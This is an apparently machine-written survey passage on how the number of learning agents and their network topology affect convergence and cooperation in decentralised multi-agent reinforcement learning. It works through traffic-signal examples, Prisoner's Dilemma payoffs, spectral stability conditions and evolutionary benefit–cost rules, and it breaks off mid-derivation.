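# How the number of agents and the shape of their network affect cooperation among learning agents in decentralised control

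## Learning agents, their graphs and the ways cooperation fails

In decentralised control, many controllers run a large system, each acting on local information, with no central controller. Road networks, power grids and teams of robots can all run this way. Engineers can write the controllers' rules by hand or let each controller find its own by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that uses trial and error to increase a numerical score. When several learners share a system, each one's score depends on what the others do, so the number of learners and the pattern of links between them matter.

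Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, simulated traffic lights on a five-by-five grid of junctions, with one learning controller, or agent, at each. Every five seconds, an agent observes how many vehicles are approaching on each incoming lane and how long the lead vehicle has waited. It then picks one of five signal phases, each a set of movements that can have green together without a collision. Five seconds later it receives its reward, which is minus the length of the queues on its incoming lanes, minus 0.2 times the waiting time there in seconds.

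The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every observation, a probability for each phase. One common route to a good policy goes through Q-values. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that follows from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. In Q-learning, which Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out along with its relatives, the agent corrects the estimate after every step:

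Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next situation, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose a traffic light's Q-value for the north–south phase is −40 in the current traffic. The light then receives a reward of −12, and its best Q-value in the next situation is −30. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted next Q-value is −12 − 27 = −39. With α = 0.1, the original Q-value moves a tenth of the way from −40 to −39 and becomes −39.9.

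An agent that always took its best-rated action might never discover a better one, so learners choose some actions at random, and the exploration rate measures how much they randomise. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the best-rated action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws an action at random. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) set ε to 0.05 in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*. Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/T). With T near zero the agent almost always takes the best-rated action, and with a large T it chooses almost uniformly at random. Mathematical work on learning in games mostly uses the softmax rule, because behaviour then varies smoothly with the Q-values.

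### Independent, central and networked learning

An independent learner updates its behaviour from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, called the Q-learning version "completely scalable", since each agent learns values only for its own actions, however large the city. But the other agents are learning too. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem if the others hold their policies fixed, a condition that cannot hold when all of them learn at once. The change in an agent's effective environment as the others learn is called non-stationarity. It makes old experience misleading, because the data a traffic light gathered last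 week come from a city in which the other lights behaved differently.

Central training avoids the problem by having one learner choose all the phases together. For the grid above, that learner would face 5²⁵ joint actions, about 3 × 10¹⁷, at every step. According to *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026), traffic researchers turned to one learner per junction because of this exponential growth and the delay of collecting all the data in one place. As a compromise, agents can train with global information in a simulator and then act on local observations alone.

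Networked agents are learners that exchange estimates, policies or messages with neighbours, without a central controller. In an early example, *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), each agent knows only its own reward and makes its own decisions. The agents exchange messages over a network whose links change over time, and aim to maximise the average return across all agents. Designs differ widely in what the agents send. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) distinguishes traffic lights that share nothing, those that share rewards, and those that share both rewards and states. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025), the agents share the parameters of their critics, the part of a learner that estimates values.

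In practice, these labels are used more loosely than the definitions suggest. All four algorithms that Pei and colleagues tested, including the two with "independent" in their names, receive vehicle counts from adjacent junctions. One also receives the neighbours' latest action probabilities, a technique that Chu and colleagues introduced to make non-stationarity easier to handle.

### Who affects whom, and who talks to whom

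A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. Here the points are agents. The interaction graph links agents that affect each other's rewards or states, and the communication graph links agents that can send each other information.

In the traffic grid, every road between adjacent junctions is an interaction link. Cars released by one light arrive at the next, and a full road blocks the junction behind it, so influence can run in both directions. A communication link is a cable or radio channel. If a cable breaks, the two lights still affect each other but can no longer coordinate by message. A cable between lights at opposite corners of the grid lets them exchange data, although neither directly affects the other's queues. Adding a road gives an agent one more neighbour whose learning disturbs it, while adding a cable gives it one more source of information about such disturbances.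 There is no reason to expect these additions to affect cooperation in the same way, and some reason to expect opposite effects.

Jing, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value-Functions*, went further and split the couplings between agents into separate graphs for states, rewards, observations and communication. One of their examples is nine warehouses that ship stock to one another. They remarked that earlier work either considered a single kind of coupling or used one graph for all kinds. The practice continues in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026), which models the "interaction structure" as a graph whose links are the available communication channels. The 2020 traffic work defines neighbours in the communication network as junctions that share a road, so the influence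 and communication graphs coincide. That is sensible engineering, but if an experiment on such a system finds that denser graphs help, it cannot show whether the extra influence or the extra information was responsible.

### Three failures under one name

"Non-cooperation" covers at least three different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar way cooperation fails is defection in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. A traffic light whose reward counts only its own queues, for example, can shorten them by releasing cars into a road that is already full, at its neighbour's expense. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Two cooperators then get 4 each, two defectors get 0 each, and if only one agent defects,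 it gets 5 and the other gets −1. Son and colleagues centred these payoffs on zero and rescaled them to suit neural networks. Subtracting 2 from each payoff and dividing by 10 gives their table, in which the first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.3 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.3, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

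Whatever the partner does, defecting raises the agent's payoff by 0.1 and lowers the partner's by 0.5. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, where a Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Learners that keep exploring settle near it, at a quantal response equilibrium. This is a stable joint strategy in which each agent plays better actions more often, but not always, given its exploration rate T. Because the advantage of defecting is always 0.1, softmax learners without memory each defect with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1/T)), which is 99 per cent at T = 0.02 and 73 per cent at T = 0.1. Dividing all the payoffs by ten leaves the dilemma unchanged but has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying T by ten, so exploration rates from two studies can be compared only after checking the scale of their payoffs.

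A coordination failure occurs when agents with aligned interests reach a bad joint outcome because their choices are incompatible. For example, traffic works if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but not if drivers mix the two. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report on failures among interacting AI systems, describes a test with two language models, one tuned to move right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and the other to move left, following Indian rules. They failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the tuning.

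Sometimes one convention is better than the other and the agents still miss it. Take two lights on the same main road, each of which can use a joint timing that lets a platoon of cars pass both without stopping, or a local timing that serves its own queue. With illustrative payoffs this is the game known as the stag hunt:

| | Partner uses joint timing | Partner uses local timing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses joint timing** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
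| **Agent uses local timing** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both lights do best in the top left cell, and neither can gain by leaving it. But if the partner uses the joint timing with probability p, the joint timing earns 4p on average and the local timing earns 2 + p, so the joint timing is better only when p exceeds two thirds. Early in training, when the lights choose almost at random, p is close to one half and the local timing does better. The local timing is therefore called the risk-dominant equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán lists its selection by noisy independent learners among the standard failures of the method. A similar failure can occur when agents have equally good conventions to choose from. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, gives a game with two such conventions and a penalty of −2 for mixing them, in which the learners move away from both towards a third option that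 is safer but worse.

The effect of exploration on cooperation depends on both the number of agents and the graph. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the probability that at least one of n ε-greedy agents is exploring at a given step as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05, that is about 10 per cent for two agents and 72 per cent for 25. In a version of the timing game that covers the whole grid, the joint timing has a payoff of 4 if every light that an agent depends on also uses it and 0 otherwise, while the local timing has payoffs of 3 and 2 in the same two cases. The joint timing is therefore the better choice only if the probability that those lights all use it is above two thirds. An exploring light picks the wrong timing half the time, so each light does so with probability 0.025. An agent that depends on four road neighbours finds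 them all using the joint timing with probability 0.975⁴, or 90 per cent. For an agent that depends on all 24 other lights, the probability is only 54 per cent, so the local timing is better even after every light has learned the joint one. Both cases have 25 learners and differ only in how many others each agent depends on.

A separate problem is that learning may never settle. Q-learning by a single agent converges under modest conditions, but several Q-learners can cycle because each adapts to what the others did, and by then the others have changed. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the reward table. In a worked example by Garrido-Merchán, two agents play a zero-sum game. Over two thousand steps, a measure of their distance from equilibrium rises from 0.036 to 1.202 while the average return stays at zero, so someone who watched only the reward curve would think that learning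 had finished.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no single learning rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game if agents adjust smoothly, without memory and without knowledge of one another's payoffs. Rules with some memory and randomisation can do better. In certain classes of games, independent learning does converge, under conditions that involve the exploration rate and the interaction graph.

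The value of a communication link depends on which of these problems the agents have. When agents share a goal, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying. In the dilemma, an announcement alone changes nothing, because defecting still yields 0.1 more reward. When learning doesn't converge, knowing a neighbour's current policy makes the changing environment easier to understand but doesn't stop it from changing.

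### Measuring a graph

An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. Average path length is the mean number of links on the shortest route between two agents, and the diameter is the number of links on the longest of these routes. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. Three graphs on ten agents show how differently these measures behave.

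| Graph | Links | Degree | Average path length | Diameter | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Star | 9 | hub 9, others 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Complete | 45 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The spectral radius measures how strongly influence can build up over the links. Suppose each agent changes its behaviour in every round by the sum of its neighbours' changes in the previous round. If all ten agents on the ring start with a change of 1, the changes double each round, so the spectral radius is 2. On the complete graph it is 9. On the star, if the hub starts with a change of 3 and the others with 1, the hub's next change is 9 and the others' is 3, so the spectral radius is 3. The star has a larger spectral radius than the ring despite having fewer links, because all its links meet at one agent. For a communication graph, the spectral gap often matters more, because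 it determines how fast averaging among neighbours brings all agents to agreement.

Growth in the number of agents is also easy to confuse with growth in their connections. The five-by-five traffic grid has a diameter of 8 and a spectral radius of about 3.5. A ten-by-ten grid has four times as many lights and a diameter of 18, but its spectral radius is only 3.8, and no grid of this kind, however large, reaches 4. In a complete graph, by contrast, the spectral radius is one less than the number of agents.

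Experiments also use randomly generated graphs, most often of three kinds. In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, every pair of agents has the same probability of being linked, independently of all other pairs. Most agents therefore have a degree, or number of links, close to the average. In the 32-agent experiments by Son and colleagues, the average degree rises from about 3 to 31 as the link probability rises from 0.1 to 1.

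A Watts–Strogatz small-world graph is built by taking a regular ring, in which each agent is linked to its nearest few neighbours (four in this case), and rewiring each link with some probability. A few rewired links act as shortcuts, so the average path length drops quickly while most links stay local.

A Barabási–Albert preferential-attachment graph grows one agent at a time. Each new agent links to m existing agents and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. Early agents tend to become hubs, while most agents keep a degree close to m.

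Raising the link probability in an Erdős–Rényi graph increases degree and shortens paths at the same time, as does raising m, so either effect could explain a change in cooperation. Rewiring a small-world graph keeps the number of links fixed, so it isolates the effect of path length better, though it also breaks up the local clusters of the original ring.

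## Theorems on when independent learning settles down

The first general results were discouraging for large systems of independent learners. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) simulated players learning random games. They drew each player's payoff for every combination of actions from a normal distribution and then kept it fixed. A parameter Γ set how far the players' interests agreed. At Γ = −1 the payoffs always sum to zero, at Γ = 0 they are unrelated, and at the maximum Γ all players receive the same payoff. Each player kept a running score for every action, let old payoffs fade at a rate α, and chose by the softmax rule with intensity β. The ratio α/β plays the same role as the exploration rate T, since players randomise more when they forget quickly or respond weakly to their scores.

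Learning reached the same resting point from every start when α/β was large, but the outcome depended on Γ when α/β was small. Players with opposed interests then mostly ended in chaos, where the probability of a single action could swing by a factor of up to 10²⁰. Players with common interests settled at one of many resting points, depending on where they began. In both cases, adding players enlarged the region without a unique resting point. For unrelated payoffs, the boundary of this region is T = √(e(p − 1)) for p players, which in the calculation's rescaled payoffs is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred.

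The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many actions per player. Sanders and colleagues could check it by simulation for at most five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each requires 10¹¹ random payoffs. With five players and four actions each, the simulations matched the formula only roughly, though the boundary moved as the formula predicts.

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* that learning in any game with N agents converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every agent's exploration parameter T exceeds δ(N − 1). The influence bound δ is the most that one other agent can change the reward from any of an agent's actions by switching its own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table of the previous section, a partner's switch changes the reward from either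 action by 0.5, so convergence is guaranteed for ten agents if T is above 4.5 and for a hundred if T is above 49.5.

In both results, every agent affects every other. Adding an agent therefore gives each existing agent a new neighbour, so the number of agents and their degree rise together, and neither result can show which of the two makes it harder for learning to settle down.

### The Q-learning dynamics

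The theorems concern a stripped-down Q-learner. Its situation never changes, so the update rule loses its discounted next Q-value. Agent k moves its Q-value for action i a small step towards r_ki, the average reward that the action would earn against the others' current probabilities, and then chooses by the softmax rule. As the steps shrink, the probability x_ki that agent k takes action i follows the Q-learning dynamics:

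(dx_ki/dt) / x_ki = r_ki − Σ_j x_kj r_kj + T_k Σ_j x_kj ln(x_kj / x_ki)

The left side is the growth rate of the probability relative to its size. On the right, the first two terms give the difference between the reward for action i and the agent's current average reward, so they raise the probability of actions that do better than average. The last term represents exploration, with strength T_k. It is positive for rare actions and grows without limit as x_ki approaches zero, so no action's probability ever reaches zero. Without this term, the equation is the replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection. Where the terms balance, each probability is proportional to e^(r/T), and the agents are at a quantal response equilibrium.

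For an agent with two actions, the dynamics are simpler in terms of the log-odds z, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. They become dz/dt = Δr − Tz, where Δr is the difference between the two actions' rewards. The exploration term −Tz pulls the agent back towards even odds, more strongly the further it is from them. The neighbours affect the agent only through Δr.

### Conditions that depend on the graph

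Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, put the agents on a graph. Every link carries a two-player game. An agent uses the same probabilities on all its links, and its payoff is the sum over them. The dynamics converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if any one of these conditions holds for every agent k:

- **Influence condition:** T_k > δ_k × the degree of agent k, where δ_k is the influence bound for that agent alone.
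- **Degree condition:** T_k > ½σ_I × the largest degree in the graph.
- **Spectral condition:** T_k > ½σ_I × the spectral radius, provided that every link carries the same game.

The intensity of identical interests, σ_I, is based on the sum of the two agents' payoffs in each cell of the table. These sums form a matrix for each link, and σ_I is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector. In the dilemma the sums are 0.4 if both agents cooperate, 0 if one does and −0.4 if neither does, so σ_I is 0.4 and half of it is 0.2. In a zero-sum game every sum is zero, so σ_I is zero and learning converges on any graph at any positive T.

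For the dilemma, the conditions give these sufficient exploration rates:

| Graph | Agents | Influence condition | Degree condition | Spectral condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ring | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Star | 10 | hub 4.5, others 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Star | 100 | hub 49.5, others 0.5 | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| Complete | 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Complete | 100 | 49.5 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

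Adding ninety agents leaves the requirements unchanged on the ring but raises every one of them elevenfold on the complete graph. The choice of measure matters for the star. Its hub has as many neighbours as any agent in a complete graph of the same size, so the degree condition gives the same figure for both, but the star's spectral radius grows only with the square root of the number of outer agents.

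The proof depends on a property called monotonicity. Suppose all agents move together from one joint strategy, x, towards another, y. At each point, their total incentive is the sum of what each would gain by going a little further. In a strictly monotone game, this total keeps falling along the way, for every choice of x and y. Such a game can have only one equilibrium. If x is an equilibrium, the agents have no incentive to move towards y. The incentive falls from there, so at y it is negative and at least one agent would do better by turning back, which means y is not an equilibrium. The same property makes a measure of the distance to the equilibrium shrink at every moment, wherever learning starts.

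Most games are not monotone, because neighbours' moves can reinforce one another. Exploration can offset this reinforcement. A quantal response equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each agent also receives a bonus for randomness equal to T times the entropy of its strategy. As an agent moves towards always taking one action, it loses more of the bonus with each further step, and this loss per step grows at a rate of at least T. Under the spectral condition's assumptions, the neighbours' influence can counteract this at a rate of at most ½σ_I times the spectral radius (which also appears in work on how errors spread among language-model agents). If T exceeds that limit, the agents' total incentive to keep moving in any direction falls as they move that way, so the modified game is monotone.

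The pattern also held in simulations of a network version of a game by Lloyd Shapley in which learners tend to cycle. With 15 agents, learning settled at a lower T on a ring than on a complete graph. As the number of agents grew, the smallest T at which learning settled stayed level on the ring, rose linearly on the complete graph and rose more slowly on the star.

These guarantees cover the worst case. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) studies the typical case by applying the random-game method of Sanders and colleagues to graphs on which all agents have the same degree, N₀. The stability boundary it derives for competitive games depends on N₀ but not on the number of agents. For unrelated payoffs, the paper's equations give a boundary of √(eN₀), which is the earlier formula with neighbours in place of other players. The exploration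 needed in a typical game thus grows with the square root of the degree, because the influences of many unrelated games partly cancel. The exploration that guarantees stability in every game grows in proportion to the degree. In one of the paper's simulations, in which 50 agents played a variant of rock-paper-scissors, a T of about 0.3 was enough on a ring, but the complete graph needed far more.

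### Random graphs

Few real networks are rings or stars. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the analysis to random graphs by bounding their spectral radius. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with N agents and link probability p, the spectral radius is, with probability at least 1 − η, no larger than

(N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/η)) + ⅔ ln(2N/η)

The first term is the expected degree, and the other two allow for unlucky draws of the random graph. For 200 agents with p = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the terms are about 10, 13 and 6. Their sum of 29 is well above the typical spectral radius of such a graph, about 11. If the expected degree stays at 10 while the number of agents rises to 20,000, the bound rises only to 36, because it then depends on the number of agents only through its logarithm.

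Turning the bound into a threshold for T requires a payoff factor. Leonte and colleagues' lemma uses σ_I as this factor because it also covers games in which two linked agents have different payoff tables and either agent may have either table. The dilemma is symmetric, so σ_I/2 is enough, and the threshold for those 200 agents is 0.2 × 29 = 5.8. The main theorem, as printed, omits the payoff factor, so it follows from the lemma only if the payoffs are scaled so that σ_I is at most 1.

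The paper also covers stochastic block graphs, which sort agents into communities with one link probability inside each community and another between communities. The bound has the same form, and its leading term is the expected degree in the densest community.

In simulations, the researchers ran the ordinary step-by-step algorithm for 4,000 rounds and recorded the smallest T at which all 50 runs converged. In the rock-paper-scissors variant with p = 0.05, a T below 2 was enough even for more than 150 agents. With p = 0.75, convergence could fail with as few as 25 agents. The smaller system was harder to stabilise because its expected degree was 18, compared with about 7.5 for the larger one. Sparse networks of 200 agents also converged. The pattern held in a game with different payoffs on every link, a case the theorem does not cover.

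A further experiment divided 200 agents into five communities of different densities. Over 1,024 runs, the sparser communities settled at lower exploration rates than the denser ones. The theorem requires every agent to explore as much as the densest community needs to, which is more than most agents need.

Leonte and colleagues contrast their 200 agents with the five at which Sanders and colleagues had already seen learning fail. This comparison somewhat overstates the graph's effect, because the games also differ. In the earlier games, a payoff depends on the whole combination of everyone's actions, while here it is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. Hussain and Belardinelli's comparison of rings with complete graphs better isolates the graph's effect, because both sides use two-player games.

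### How much the thresholds overstate

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the dilemma, independent learners settle on every graph at every positive T, whether or not they meet the thresholds in the table. Defecting earns 0.1 more per neighbour whatever the neighbours do, so for an agent with d neighbours, the log-odds z of cooperating follow dz/dt = −0.1d − Tz. The equation doesn't depend on what other agents do, so z goes to −0.1d/T from any start.

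The conditions miss this because σ_I depends on the size of the joint payoffs, and not only on how one agent's choice alters another's incentives. Adding a constant to every payoff changes σ_I but does not affect a softmax learner. If Son and colleagues had divided their payoffs by ten without centring them on zero, σ_I would be 0.97 instead of 0.4, and the sufficient rate on a ring would also be 0.97. Both figures are valid guarantees for the same learners, so it is worth trying to shift the payoffs before using the conditions.

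Degree matters in these models because payoffs add up over neighbours, so an agent with nine neighbours has nine times as much at stake as an agent with one. Suppose each agent instead receives the average over its neighbours, on a regular graph, where every agent has the same degree d. Every payoff is then d times smaller, so σ_I is 0.4/d, while the spectral radius is d. The sufficient T is therefore ½ × (0.4/d) × d = 0.2 on both the ring and the complete graph, whatever the number of agents. For random games with unrelated payoffs, averaging reverses the effect of degree, because dividing the payoffs by N₀ changes the boundary from √(eN₀) to √(e/N₀), which falls as neighbours are added.

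The claim that dense interaction graphs destabilise learning holds for systems in which each extra neighbour adds to the rewards or penalties an agent can receive. An example is a traffic light that is penalised for the total queue on all its approaches. When each extra neighbour instead reduces the influence of the others, the theorems give no reason to prefer a sparse graph.

### Settling is not cooperating

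On a ring at the sufficient rate of T = 0.4, defecting on both links earns 0.2 more than cooperating, so each agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38. On the complete graph of ten agents, the advantage of defecting is 0.9 and the sufficient rate is 1.8. The ratio of advantage to rate is again 0.5, so the probability of cooperating is the same, as it is on every regular graph at its sufficient rate. On the star at T = 0.6, the hub cooperates with probability 0.18 because it can defect on nine links at once, while each outer agent cooperates with probability 0.46.

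These agents cooperate only because they randomise. As T grows, the probability of cooperating approaches one half and never passes it. Practical exploration rates are also much lower than the guaranteed ones. The ε-greedy learners of Son and colleagues take the action that they rate worse only 2.5 per cent of the time. On a ring, softmax learners cooperate that rarely at a T of about 0.055, a seventh of the sufficient rate. They still settle, on almost universal defection. (Simulated deep learners that remember past rounds have other options, such as reciprocity, which this model leaves out.)

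In a coordination game, raising exploration enough to make the equilibrium unique can remove the equilibrium that every agent prefers. An example is the two-light timing game of the previous section on a ring, where each light plays it with both neighbours. If a neighbour uses the joint timing with probability p, the expected payoff from the joint timing on that link is 3p − 2 higher than from the alternative. At an exploration rate of T = 0.6, there are two stable equilibria in which all lights behave alike. Each light uses the joint timing 94 per cent of the time in one and about 0.1 per cent in the other. At T = 0.65 the better equilibrium no longer exists, and from every start the lights converge to using the joint timing 0.2 per cent of the time. The theorem's guaranteed rate for this ring is T = 9.6, at which the lights choose almost at random.

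Exploration also moves agents away from a Nash equilibrium, and Hussain and colleagues calculated by how much. At a quantal response equilibrium, the most that any agent could gain by changing its strategy alone is the largest value, over all agents, of

T_k [ max_i ln x_ki − Σ_j x_kj ln x_kj ]

The bracketed term is zero for an agent that plays all its actions equally often. It is at most 0.28 with two actions, and this limit grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. For the dilemma at the sufficient rates, the gain is 0.08 on a ring, 0.34 on a complete graph of ten agents and 3.7 on a complete graph of a hundred.

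To narrow the gap, the 2024 paper proposes starting from an exploration rate T that guarantees convergence, then repeatedly lowering T for whichever agent has the most to gain. The procedure stops when learning no longer converges and keeps the last stable outcome. Across 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this brought the learners closer to a Nash equilibrium. However, it needs somebody who can watch all the agents and set their exploration rates, which is awkward for decentralised control.

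Being close to a Nash equilibrium is not always desirable. In the dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium gives each agent −0.2 per link, whereas the half-random behaviour at the ring's threshold gives about −0.05. By contrast, when Hussain and colleagues raised T in 35 random games with five or seven players, the total payoff fell on average, although not in every game. In two games where learners cycle at low T, the agents' payoffs were higher while they cycled than after they settled. For one class of such cases, the 2023 paper proves that the total payoff over time is at least as high as at the equilibrium. The proof requires three conditions: payoffs are sums of two-player games, the agents have no regret in the long run (no fixed strategy would have given them a higher average payoff), and their time-averaged strategies approach the equilibrium.

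### From the equations to working learners

The Q-learning dynamics assume that every agent knows the average reward of every action, including those it did not take. In practice, a learner sees one noisy reward at a time, and the guarantees for such *individual* Q-learners are much weaker. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), there are proofs that they reach Nash equilibria in two-player games with either opposed or common interests, but none for games with more players.

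Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* that, when noise never fades, a broad family of learning rules does not converge in general in games with continuous actions. If the game is strongly monotone, play may leave the neighbourhood of the equilibrium infinitely often, but it always returns in finite time and spends most of its time there. Without strong monotonicity, these guarantees can fail. Enough exploration makes the modified game strongly monotone, so the network conditions may still help predict when noisy learners will mostly stay near an equilibrium.

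Whether learning settles also depends on step size. In continuous time, Q-learners whose interests align through a shared objective settle, though possibly on a poor outcome. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied congestion games, such as choosing between roads, with learners that update in discrete steps. They proved that a large and diverse population can behave chaotically even when interests are strongly aligned, and that the chaos destabilises the best equilibria and leaves everyone worse off. A designer therefore cannot rely on common goals alone to keep learning stable.

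The equations describe deep learners even less well. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what models of this type omit, including the replay of stored experience and the neural networks that estimate values. Another gap is situations that change, as when a traffic light faces a different queue at every step. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) covers changing situations for zero-sum games on networks, by defining a unique quantal response equilibrium at each stage and working backwards from the last stage. For games that are not zero-sum, both Hussain and colleagues and Leonte and colleagues leave changing situations to future work.

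These papers often call the network a communication network, but its links determine payoffs and carry no messages, so the theorems are about the interaction graph. Leonte and colleagues suggest that a robot swarm's designer could control this graph by adjusting the robots' communication range. That would work if robots affected each other only by radio. But robots that share a corridor will still block one another even when their radio range is shorter, and they will have less warning.

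## Theorems on when cooperation spreads over a graph

Independent learners without memory end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever graph connects them. In an older body of theory that grew out of evolutionary biology, the graph can determine whether cooperation takes over. Each agent in this theory either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, and occasionally copies a neighbour that is doing well instead of learning from its own rewards. Biologists interpret the copying as reproduction, in which the offspring of fit individuals take over neighbouring sites.

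In the standard game, a cooperator incurs a cost c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. Setting b = 5 and c = 1 gives the dilemma from the first section before rescaling.

### Clusters and the benefit–cost–degree rule

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the pioneering model in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* in 1992. As *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes it, their agents occupy a lattice and interact only with their four or eight immediate neighbours. In every round, each agent copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

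With b = 5, c = 1 and four neighbours (Nowak and May's own payoffs were slightly different), a lone cooperator earns −4 while the defectors around it earn 5, so it disappears. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member loses 4 by helping its four neighbours and gains 10 from the two that help it, which leaves it with 6. A defector beside the block has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 5, so it copies a member of the block and the cluster grows. A lone defector among cooperators earns 20, and its four neighbours copy it. This produces a cross of five defectors, of which the outer four earn only 15 each. Every cooperator bordering the cross also has a cooperating neighbour that earns 16, so defection spreads no further.

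In 2006, *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, by Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, replaced this kind of case-by-case reasoning with a general condition. Copying favours cooperation if b/c > k, where k is the degree. Here "favours" means that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors eventually takes over the population with probability greater than 1/N, which would be its probability if payoffs had no effect. In the paper's main model, a randomly chosen agent copies the strategy of a neighbour, picked with probability proportional to the neighbour's fitness. Fitness is 1 − w + wP, where P is the neighbour's total payoff. The value of w is small, which is called weak selection, so the game only slightly affects who copies whom.

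The argument compares a cooperator and a defector that are both neighbours of the agent about to copy. That agent contributes equally to both payoffs, so it drops out, and each of the two has k − 1 other neighbours. Let q_C|C be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q_C|D the probability that a defector's neighbour does. The payoffs are then:

- cooperator: b(k − 1)q_C|C − ck
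- defector: b(k − 1)q_C|D

Copying makes neighbours alike, and Ohtsuki and colleagues estimated how alike with a pair approximation, which tracks the strategies of linked pairs and ignores larger patterns. Under weak selection it gives (k − 1)(q_C|C − q_C|D) = 1, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. The difference between their payoffs is therefore b − ck. For b = 5 and c = 1, this difference is +3 at degree 2, +1 at degree 4 and −3 at degree 8, because each link adds 1 to the cost of helping while the benefit from the extra cooperating neighbour stays at 5.

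The result depends on the copying rule. If the agent can also keep its own strategy, with a probability that depends on its own fitness, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. A ratio of 5 is then still enough at degree 2 but no longer at degree 4. If a fit agent instead passes its strategy to a random neighbour, copying never favours cooperation. The competing cooperator and defector are then neighbours, so the defector gains a cooperating neighbour, which cancels the cooperator's advantage of having one more cooperating neighbour than the defector.

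### Any graph, and any number of agents

*Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) called the original calculation clever but nonrigorous and gave a rigorous proof of the rule. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) then found an exact condition for cooperation to spread on any graph under weak selection, with payoffs averaged over neighbours.

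Their method follows strategies backwards in time. An agent got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so each strategy's ancestry is a random walk on the graph. The expected time until two agents' walks meet equals the expected total time for which those agents have different strategies. Let t_n be the average of this time for agents at the two ends of an n-step random walk. Cooperation has the advantage if a cooperator earns more than an agent two steps away, because those are the agents it competes with to be copied. This holds when

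b(t₃ − t₁) > c t₂

so, provided that t₃ exceeds t₁, the ratio b/c has to exceed t₂/(t₃ − t₁). The times come from a set of linear equations that a computer solves quickly.

On a graph of N agents in which everyone has degree k, the equations give t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k. The critical ratio is therefore (N − 2)/(N/k − 2):

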